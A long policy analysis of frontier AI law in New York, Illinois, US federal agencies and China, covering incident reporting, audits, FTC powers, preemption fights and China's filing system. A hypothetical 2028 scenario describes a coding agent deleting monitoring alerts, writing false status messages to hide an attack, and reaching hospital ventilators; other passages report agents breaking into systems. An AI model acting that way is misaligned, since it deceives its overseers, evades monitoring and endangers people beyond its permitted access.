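New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, the day after California sued OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. From January, she can sue large developers on the same four grounds as California's Attorney General. As in California, smaller frontier developers face none of these penalties.

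New York cannot penalise anyone under the RAISE Act until 1 January 2027. A developer that published no framework in 2026 did not violate the Act, and the July break-ins happened too early to count as violations. Attorney General Letitia James could still use older fraud and consumer protection laws, as California's attorney general did.

Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reports that the centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks. Its researchers could tell DIGIT about technical weaknesses that lawyers might miss. But the RAISE Act gives neither DIGIT nor the centre a right to test a model, so the centre needs the developer's permission for any access beyond the public version.

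Hochul is considering a further law. At her press conference on 21 September, she said the state was looking at "kill switches", emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down an advanced model that acts out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). It matters who would decide to use them. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, which is different from letting an official order a shutdown. The legislature would probably have to enact either requirement, because DIGIT's power to add duties by regulation concerns reporting and publication.

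### Illinois's version

Illinois uses the same thresholds and definitions as the final New York law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers the same 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours in an emergency, and requires large developers to register or pay $1,000 a day. The maximum penalties are also $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can sue for them.

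The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single agency, supervises developers under SB 315. Unlike New York's DIGIT, it has no general power to add reporting duties. But developers must send incident reports to both the agency and the Attorney General, so the Attorney General, who can sue, does not have to rely on the agency to pass them on.

Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 315 also protects whistleblowers. It covers the same kind of employees as California's law and lets them use the Attorney General's existing Workplace Rights Hotline. In New York, whistleblowers would have to rely on the state's general labour law.

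Registration and the whistleblower protections apply from 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, on 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The delay makes little difference for frameworks, because large developers already need one in California and will soon need one in New York. However, it means that no state will require an audit in 2027.

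If the agency designates an equivalent federal law, a developer can comply with that law instead of SB 315's requirements. The federal law would have to require independent audits at least as strict as SB 315's. New York's similar provision covers only incident reports.

### How the audits work

From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with Section 10 of the Act. That section covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements, but not the duty to report incidents. The auditor would still look at incidents to some extent, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to them. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after 2028 begins gets 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

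The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The state does not approve or register auditors. An auditor that wants to be rehired the next year has an incentive to be lenient.

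SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, such standards cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and stay independent, while separate accounting rules determine what a company's accounts should look like. AI safety has no equivalent of those accounting rules, so auditors have no settled measure of how safe a model should be.

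The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself. An auditor could argue that it needs to run the model to check a claim about test results, while the developer could offer the records of those tests instead.

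The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also explain how it worked and what information it reviewed, so a reader could tell a thorough audit from one based on a few interviews. The lead auditor signs the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows the developer to redact the copy they see. The developer must explain its redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

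Under the Act, unredacted reports held by officials are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, so the lawmakers seem to have expected the state to obtain some anyway. The Attorney General would probably need a subpoena or a lawsuit to get one.

A developer that fails to get the audit can owe up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. A bad audit result carries no penalty in itself, but if the auditor finds that the developer broke its framework, the Attorney General can sue over that breach. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does poor work.

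### Whether the audits help an enforcer

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from developers' own documents about themselves to independent verification. This is the best argument for the audits, because state officials cannot enter a laboratory and read its test logs, and most could not interpret them anyway. California's Attorney General has accused OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little beyond public documents and redacted messages. Under a law like Illinois's, he would at least have had a signed report by someone who had seen the unredacted framework and could name the controls that failed.

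An audit would also have been useful when OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor would have had to decide whether releasing the model without the extra safeguards was a material deviation and explain its conclusion. California's Attorney General could have disagreed, but he would have had more to start with than a press statement and a campaign group's complaint.

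The objection is that an audit checks a company only against its own framework. In the earlier example, the invented developer Larkfield promised tests by three outside laboratories and used two, while its competitor made a vague promise and ran a single test. The auditors would have to report a deviation at Larkfield, but they could find that the competitor complied. A reader comparing the two results would wrongly conclude that the competitor had been more careful. The audits could therefore add to the incentive to make vague promises.

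The objection is mostly right but goes slightly too far. The auditor also checks the Act's own requirements, such as whether the framework covers all ten topics and whether the company's statements are false or misleading. If a company claimed in its transparency report that a model had failed to plan a cyberattack, but internal records showed it had succeeded, the auditor should find the contradiction, however vague the framework was. The assessment of internal controls does not depend entirely on the framework either. An auditor can report that nobody senior has the authority to stop a release, even if the company never promised to give anyone that authority.

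The audits could give Illinois good evidence that a company lied or broke a promise, but much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. The audit reports will also arrive late, since a developer might release a model in February and not receive the report until the following winter. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Stronger minimum standards for the frameworks would improve the audits more than stricter rules for auditors would, because auditors would be checking developers against better frameworks.

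AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' general approach, arguing that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair reason to keep technical tests out of a statute, but a less convincing reason to let each company set its own minimum standards, since a state could update its standards by regulation.

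### One incident in both states

In March 2028, Larkfield uses a coding agent internally. The agent runs on a frontier model that Larkfield also sells in New York and Illinois. On Monday 6 March, an engineer notices that some monitoring alerts are missing and suspects a software fault. The next afternoon, the logs show that the agent deleted the alerts and wrote false status messages to hide an attack on outside computers. Nobody had designed a test to provoke this behaviour. On Wednesday morning, Larkfield discovers that the agent can now control ventilators in a Chicago hospital.

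The agent deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and the attack suggests a materially higher catastrophic risk. The incident therefore fits the deception clause in both laws, even though nobody has been hurt.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 March, 10:00 | The engineer sees that alerts are missing | Probably no duty to report yet | The same |
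| Tuesday 7 March, 15:00 | The logs reveal the deception | The 72 hours begin | The 72 hours begin |
| Wednesday 8 March, 09:00 | Larkfield finds the danger to patients | The 24 hours begin | The 24 hours begin |
| Thursday 9 March, 09:00 | The emergency deadline passes | An appropriate authority must know | The same |
| Friday 10 March, 15:00 | The incident report is due | To DIGIT | To the emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
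| 30 April | New York's internal-use summary is due | To DIGIT | To the agency, every three months or on an agreed schedule |

A single call to the FBI on Wednesday could meet the 24-hour reporting duty in both states, because a developer can report to any law-enforcement or public-safety agency that has jurisdiction and is appropriate for the incident. It would be wise for Larkfield to call the hospital first, although neither law requires it.

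Larkfield's lawyers might want to wait until Thursday afternoon, when its safety committee meets to decide whether this was a critical safety incident. Waiting would not extend the deadline in Illinois, where the 72 hours start once the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred. In New York, they start from either a formal determination or such facts, so Larkfield could claim that it had until Sunday. A court would probably reject this claim, because accepting it would let a company delay its report by delaying the meeting.

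If Larkfield reports on Sunday, each Attorney General could sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation. They could also sue if its framework promised daily checks of the monitoring system and nobody did them. Neither law lets officials order Larkfield to switch the agent off. DIGIT can send questions to Larkfield's contact and can require answers if it has already adopted a rule on information after incidents.

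Larkfield's auditor may cover the failure in its report for 2028. Larkfield would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy, and it might black out the details on cybersecurity grounds. The annual reports due from both states by January 2029 would include the incident only in anonymised, aggregated form.

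## United States federal power: consumer law and attempts to override the states

As of 4 December 2026, no federal statute set duties specifically for frontier developers, so a federal official worried about a frontier model had to rely on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. Keith (2026) reported that week, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that states had moved ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. Congress has passed narrower AI laws. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics up to August, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

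### The reporting duty that ended with a signature

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence and lets it demand information from industry. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

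The order could only require developers to report information. A developer with alarming test results had to send them to the government, but could release the model immediately afterwards. Under the Defense Production Act, a wilful failure to report is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, though the prison term might deter an executive.

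In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report to the government, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had directed. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation that September to make the reports quarterly, but did not finish it before Biden left office. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote in Congress because Congress had never enacted the reporting duty, and there was no final regulation to repeal. A later president could revive the duty by executive order, provided Congress keeps the Act's information powers in force.

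### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither test depends on how much computing power a company used, so the ban covers a small AI start-up as well as OpenAI.

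The FTC's main investigative tool is the civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena for documents, written answers and testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to answer, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the FTC order companies to report on their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In October 2026 it sent such orders to nine companies about personalised prices and pay, and gave them 45 days to answer, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). It could use the same power to ask frontier developers about their safety tests.

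The FTC's financial powers are much weaker. It normally cannot obtain a fine for a first unfair or deceptive practice. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual route through the courts to recover consumers' money. It can still recover money for dishonest or fraudulent conduct, but by a slower route. The FTC can seek fines straight away if a company breaks certain rules, such as those on children's privacy, but no such rule covers catastrophic risk.

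Most FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts requirements that often last 20 years. Violating the order can bring a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. If a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, advertised outside safety tests that never took place, the FTC could make it stop advertising them and agree to regular assessments, but could not fine it. If Larkfield then went 100 days without a required assessment, it could owe up to about $5.3 million.

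A consent order can also affect the model. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures. The FTC would find it harder to impose such terms on a company that contested them. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because its requirement for "reasonable" data security was too vague to enforce. An order to test AI agents "safely" would have the same problem, so the FTC would have to specify the safeguards.

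Consent orders also depend on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC banned the AI writing service Rytr from offering a tool that could generate fake reviews. The next year, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, citing Trump's AI policy.

### From chatbots to runaway agents

The FTC began investigating OpenAI in 2023 over its handling of personal data and false statements that ChatGPT made about people. In January 2024 it ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and three large technology companies to explain their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. None of these inquiries was mainly about catastrophic risk.

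On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had helped both companies analyse their safety incidents. The agency had launched it earlier that year, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). METR's records could help the FTC check the companies' accounts of the incidents.

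The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC would not confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic warned investors in its application to go public that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

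The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, which is probably the easier kind to bring. If a company told customers that it monitored its agents constantly, and the FTC found from the company's logs that it didn't, the agency would not need to prove that anyone was hurt. It would still need to show that the claim mattered to customers, and many people who use a chatbot have never read anything about how its developer tests it.

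An unfairness case could address the unsafe tests directly. Users of a hacked website could not have avoided the risk, because they did not know about the test. But the developers could argue that the break-ins did little damage to consumers and that testing for hacking ability has large benefits. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has said that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, Infobae reports. That view would help the agency, because a company could hardly blame the break-ins on a rogue system if the system was following instructions.

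By 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company. Its independence is in doubt. Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in 2025, which gave the White House more control, and only two Republicans now sit on the five-seat commission, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. The investigation could produce a strict order or end without public action, depending partly on what the President wants.

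### An accord that nobody can enforce

One day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulatory. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

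The accord could still matter in court. If a company advertises that it follows the accord and then ignores it, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. The company could avoid that risk by saying as little as possible about its compliance, or by leaving the accord.

Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Encode, urged the Senate not to rely on voluntary commitments, which they wrote "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

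In October Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, went further than the accord. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had misused government systems, the group announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix such incidents, according to Curi. A presidential task force has no general power to make binding rules for private companies, so a statute would have to authorize any fine for late reporting. Companies still have good reason to comply, since one of the group's leaders is also investigating them.

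### The enforcement powers Congress is considering

Trump said in September that existing law gave the government adequate tools. Members of Congress from both parties disagree, and several of their bills would create powers that no American regulator has.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights for government tests. A developer that did not comply could not release its model, even as open source. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

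Senator Mark Warner has two AI bills with similar aims. In July 2026, the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) announced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through a secure testing environment before deployment and give the National Security Agency access to them. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that a company refusing access would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on sale without the agency's guidance, but the Attorney General would first have to give it seven days to comply. Before the November elections, Warner also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, as part of a push for stronger federal oversight described in PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

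Under the state laws, a company might treat a single $1 million penalty as a business expense. Daily penalties solve this problem if they are large enough. A penalty of $100,000 a day adds up to $36.5 million over a year, which a company earning billions from a model might choose to pay. At $1 million a day, the total would be $365 million.

Other proposals would let officials stop a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An under secretary would license independent organisations to assess developers, and companies that defied the government could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers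 pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a different approach in September. Under their draft, the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also debating a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Involving a judge would protect companies from an official's bad judgment or political grudge, but it might delay an urgent block by days.

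Another Senate bill would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). This would be a smaller change but could give the agency the specific legal duties it now lacks.

None of these proposals has become law, and any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

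### Could Congress cancel the state laws?

Congress has the clearest power to override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce between the states and makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Because developers sell their models across the country, the states would have little chance of winning an argument that Congress lacks this power, and they mostly argue instead that Congress should not use it.

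In 2025, Republicans tried to ban most state AI regulation for ten years through a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead.

Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, also called the Great American AI Act, would have replaced those laws with fairly similar federal duties and penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In a letter that June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the override, fearing that companies would use it in court against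 many other state laws, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the three state laws. But it would leave generally applicable state laws in place, so California could probably continue its case against OpenAI under them.

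On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep stricter laws but not weaker ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Under her version, somebody would have to decide which law is stricter. New York requires faster incident reports than California, for example, but California protects whistleblowers and New York's act doesn't. A court could compare the laws duty by duty, although the companies would probably prefer that it compare them as a whole.

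The industry argues that companies should follow one national rule instead of 50 different ones. CCIA, the American parent of the trade association that opposed the European powers, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and is of little use in judging the frontier laws, which bind only a few companies and are largely copied from each other. A company can comply with all three incident-reporting rules by meeting the shortest deadline.

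Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker in Utah, argues that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He told a panel covered by Keith that even a short freeze on state laws worries him because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His is the better argument for now, since a freeze without strong federal rules would leave developers with fewer duties while their models may be changing most.

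### The President's attempt to do it without Congress

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose certain federal broadband money.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration's lawyers have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with an existing federal statute. States can argue against the funding threat that Congress controls federal spending, and that officials may not add grant conditions Congress did not authorise.

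The order also asked the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state law. The theory is that a state forces a developer to mislead customers if it makes the developer alter a model's truthful answers. On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement taking this position. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The statement was still a proposal in late November.

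Even if the theory is right, it barely applies to the frontier laws. SB 53 requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, which they can do without changing any of their models' answers. The FTC's example was Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, which the state had already replaced, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

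Colorado also shows that lawsuits can help change a state law without a judgment. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a much lighter replacement. Frankel (2026), in *AI Reporter*, attributes the change to industry pressure as well as the legal challenges.

The White House has also used political pressure. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which resembled SB 53, and the bill died in the state Senate. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that other states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning, and Illinois adopted SB 315 the following month.

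At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's account of the administration's campaign mentioned federal litigation only against Colorado. By then there was no widely reported suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and all three laws remained intact.

### The constitutional arguments

A developer or the Justice Department could argue that these laws interfere with interstate commerce. Even where Congress has not legislated, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or that place a burden on interstate trade clearly greater than their local benefits. A company cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so a strict California rule could in effect govern the whole country.

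The states have a good reply. Their laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike, and New York's applies only to models with some connection to the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were outside California. Writing a safety framework also costs little compared with training a frontier model. The challenge would be stronger against a state that ordered a company to change or withdraw a model everywhere, but none of these laws authorises such an order.

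The free-speech argument is a greater threat to the states. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. They are more suspicious when a state makes a company express opinions on a disputed subject, and experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

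California has already lost two similar arguments. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, held that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, or require online services to assess in writing how their content might harm children. A challenger would compare both requirements with the published risk assessments under SB 53.

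California could answer that those laws concerned what people say online, while SB 53 concerns the safety of a product. This distinction is reasonable but not certain to succeed, because a forecast of what a model might do is partly an opinion. A developer can also state in its framework that it considers catastrophic risk remote. Incident reports should be easier to defend, since they describe events and go to officials rather than the public. The reporting duties could survive even if a court struck down the published assessments.

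A ruling from the Ninth Circuit would not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to different circuits. Developers may also be reluctant to bring the first case. OpenAI would look inconsistent if it sued to overturn SB 53 after asking California to strengthen it. Instead, a developer may first raise the free-speech argument as a defence, when an attorney general sues it for a penalty under one of these laws.

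## China's filing and registration rules

China's national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can in effect make a developer wait for approval before it releases a model, which no American regulator can currently do. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first get the CAC's approval, though the rules call this step a "filing" rather than a licence.

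China has no general AI statute. The CAC and several ministries have issued rules on particular technologies, and most of the penalties come from broader laws on cybersecurity and data. None of the rules discussed here has a threshold for computing power or revenue. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a filing for generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (AGORA's translation). Rules from 2018 apply this phrase to forums, chat groups, live streams and other services that let people express opinions or could move them to act together. In practice, regulators apply it to almost any chatbot open to the public.

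### Two procedures with similar names

Algorithm filing, the older procedure, began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms. According to the law firm Han Kun's overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), these rules cover news feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shops. Under Article 24, in Toner, Creemers and Webster's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a provider files its name, the algorithm's type and purpose, and a self-assessment within 10 working days of starting the service. If the documents are complete, officials must grant the filing within 30 working days and publish a filing number. The procedure is a notification because the service is already running and the rules give officials no ground for rejecting a complete file.

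In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" extended algorithm filing to software that generates or alters text, images, voices and video. The rules also cover "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology to others. If an online bookshop runs a chatbot on Alibaba's model, both companies may have to file. That June, the state-run Global Times reported that regulators had told providers and technical supporters that had not yet filed to do so as soon as possible.

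The newer procedure examines a whole generative AI service, including the model behind it. The CAC bases it on the Interim Measures of August 2023, which it issued with six other government bodies. Article 17 of the Measures mentions only a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. The CAC developed the separate service filing through its own practice, and a company with its own public chatbot generally has to complete both the algorithm filing and the service filing.

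The CAC uses "registration" for a lighter procedure than the service filing, covering applications that call a model someone else has already filed. English-language reports often use the word for the service filing itself.

| | Algorithm filing | Service filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Rules of 2022 and 2023 | Interim Measures, as the CAC applies them | The same |
| What it covers | An algorithm used in a public service | A generative AI service, including its model | An application that calls a filed model |
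| Who handles it | National or provincial regulators | The provincial office, then the CAC | The local office |
| When | Within 10 working days after the service starts | In practice, before public launch | In practice, before public launch |
| Deadline for officials | 30 working days | None in the Measures | None in the Measures |

### How a service gets through

The provider first assesses its own service. The main guide is a national standard in force since November 2025, translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. According to CSET, the standard builds on a February 2024 technical document, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces in English. The 2024 document gives numerical criteria for the tests.

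The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of the risks concern "core socialist values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, and the others cover commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider tests the model on at least 1,000 of the questions, chosen at random, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

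Two more question sets, with at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. The model should refuse everything in the first set, such as a request to write separatist propaganda. It should answer the questions in the second set, including ones about China's political system, history and culture. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses every political question.

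Providers should also not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful. People must check at least 4,000 items chosen at random from all the training data, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

The provider then applies to the internet regulator in its province. The application usually contains the self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Officials also test the model with their own questions. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI had gone through this review. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months.

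If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the file to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision and publishes the service's name and filing number. A provider must then display the name and filing number of the model it uses, either prominently in the application or on its product page. App stores and business customers can use the number to check whether the model has a filing.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it accepted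 in all of 2025.

ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures are not counts of models or companies. The CAC's notice also doesn't list rejections or waiting times, so a rising total could mean the review has become easier or more companies are applying.

### Why a filing works as permission

Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but gave access only to invited users. On 31 August, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, Baidu and several competitors opened their chatbots to everyone, having received approval. Under the 10-day rule for algorithms as written, they could have launched first and filed afterwards.

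Other companies help enforce the requirement. Article 13 of the deep-synthesis rules (AGORA, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022) requires app stores to check a service's security assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove services that break the rules. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store around the start of August 2023. The 2024 technical document also directs providers to build only on filed models, which in practice keeps most foreign models out of Chinese products.

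Apple has also had to file its own AI features. It launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024. A November 2026 headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reported that Apple had completed a Chinese filing to extend the service to tablets and laptops.

The CAC probably calls the procedure a "filing" because this avoids the limits that China's Administrative Licensing Law places on licences. That law does not let ministries create licences through their own rules. It also entitles applicants to a decision within a fixed time, normally 20 working days, and to written reasons for a refusal. The Measures set no deadline for a filing, so a company whose application has stalled for months cannot complain that one was missed, and it may have no formal refusal to challenge.

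### Powers after release

Regulators can still intervene after a service has been filed. Their powers are spread over several sets of rules, with the most severe in the Cybersecurity Law. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the amended version in effect from 1 January 2026.

| Power | When officials can use it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Demand explanations, data and technical help | During an inspection | Interim Measures, Article 19 |
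| Summon the company's head to a meeting | After an incident, or if the network has a fairly serious security risk | Cybersecurity Law, Article 58 |
| Order the company to fix a problem by a deadline | After a violation | Interim Measures, Article 21; 2022 rules, Article 31 |
| Have the company stop new sign-ups, updates or other services | If they find a larger information-security risk | Deep-synthesis rules, Article 21 |
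| Suspend a generative AI service | If the company refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | Interim Measures, Article 21 |
| Cancel an algorithm filing | If the company obtained it with false or concealed information | 2022 rules, Article 33 |
| Close an app or revoke a business licence | If the company fails to stop banned information and the case is serious | Cybersecurity Law, Article 69 |
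| Have a foreign service blocked | If it does not meet Chinese rules | Interim Measures, Article 20 |

The deep-synthesis rules grant the broadest power, because officials can stop sign-ups or services if they find a risk, without showing that the company broke a rule. The Interim Measures are narrower as written, because they allow a suspension only where other laws do not cover the problem, and only if the company refuses to correct it or the case is serious.

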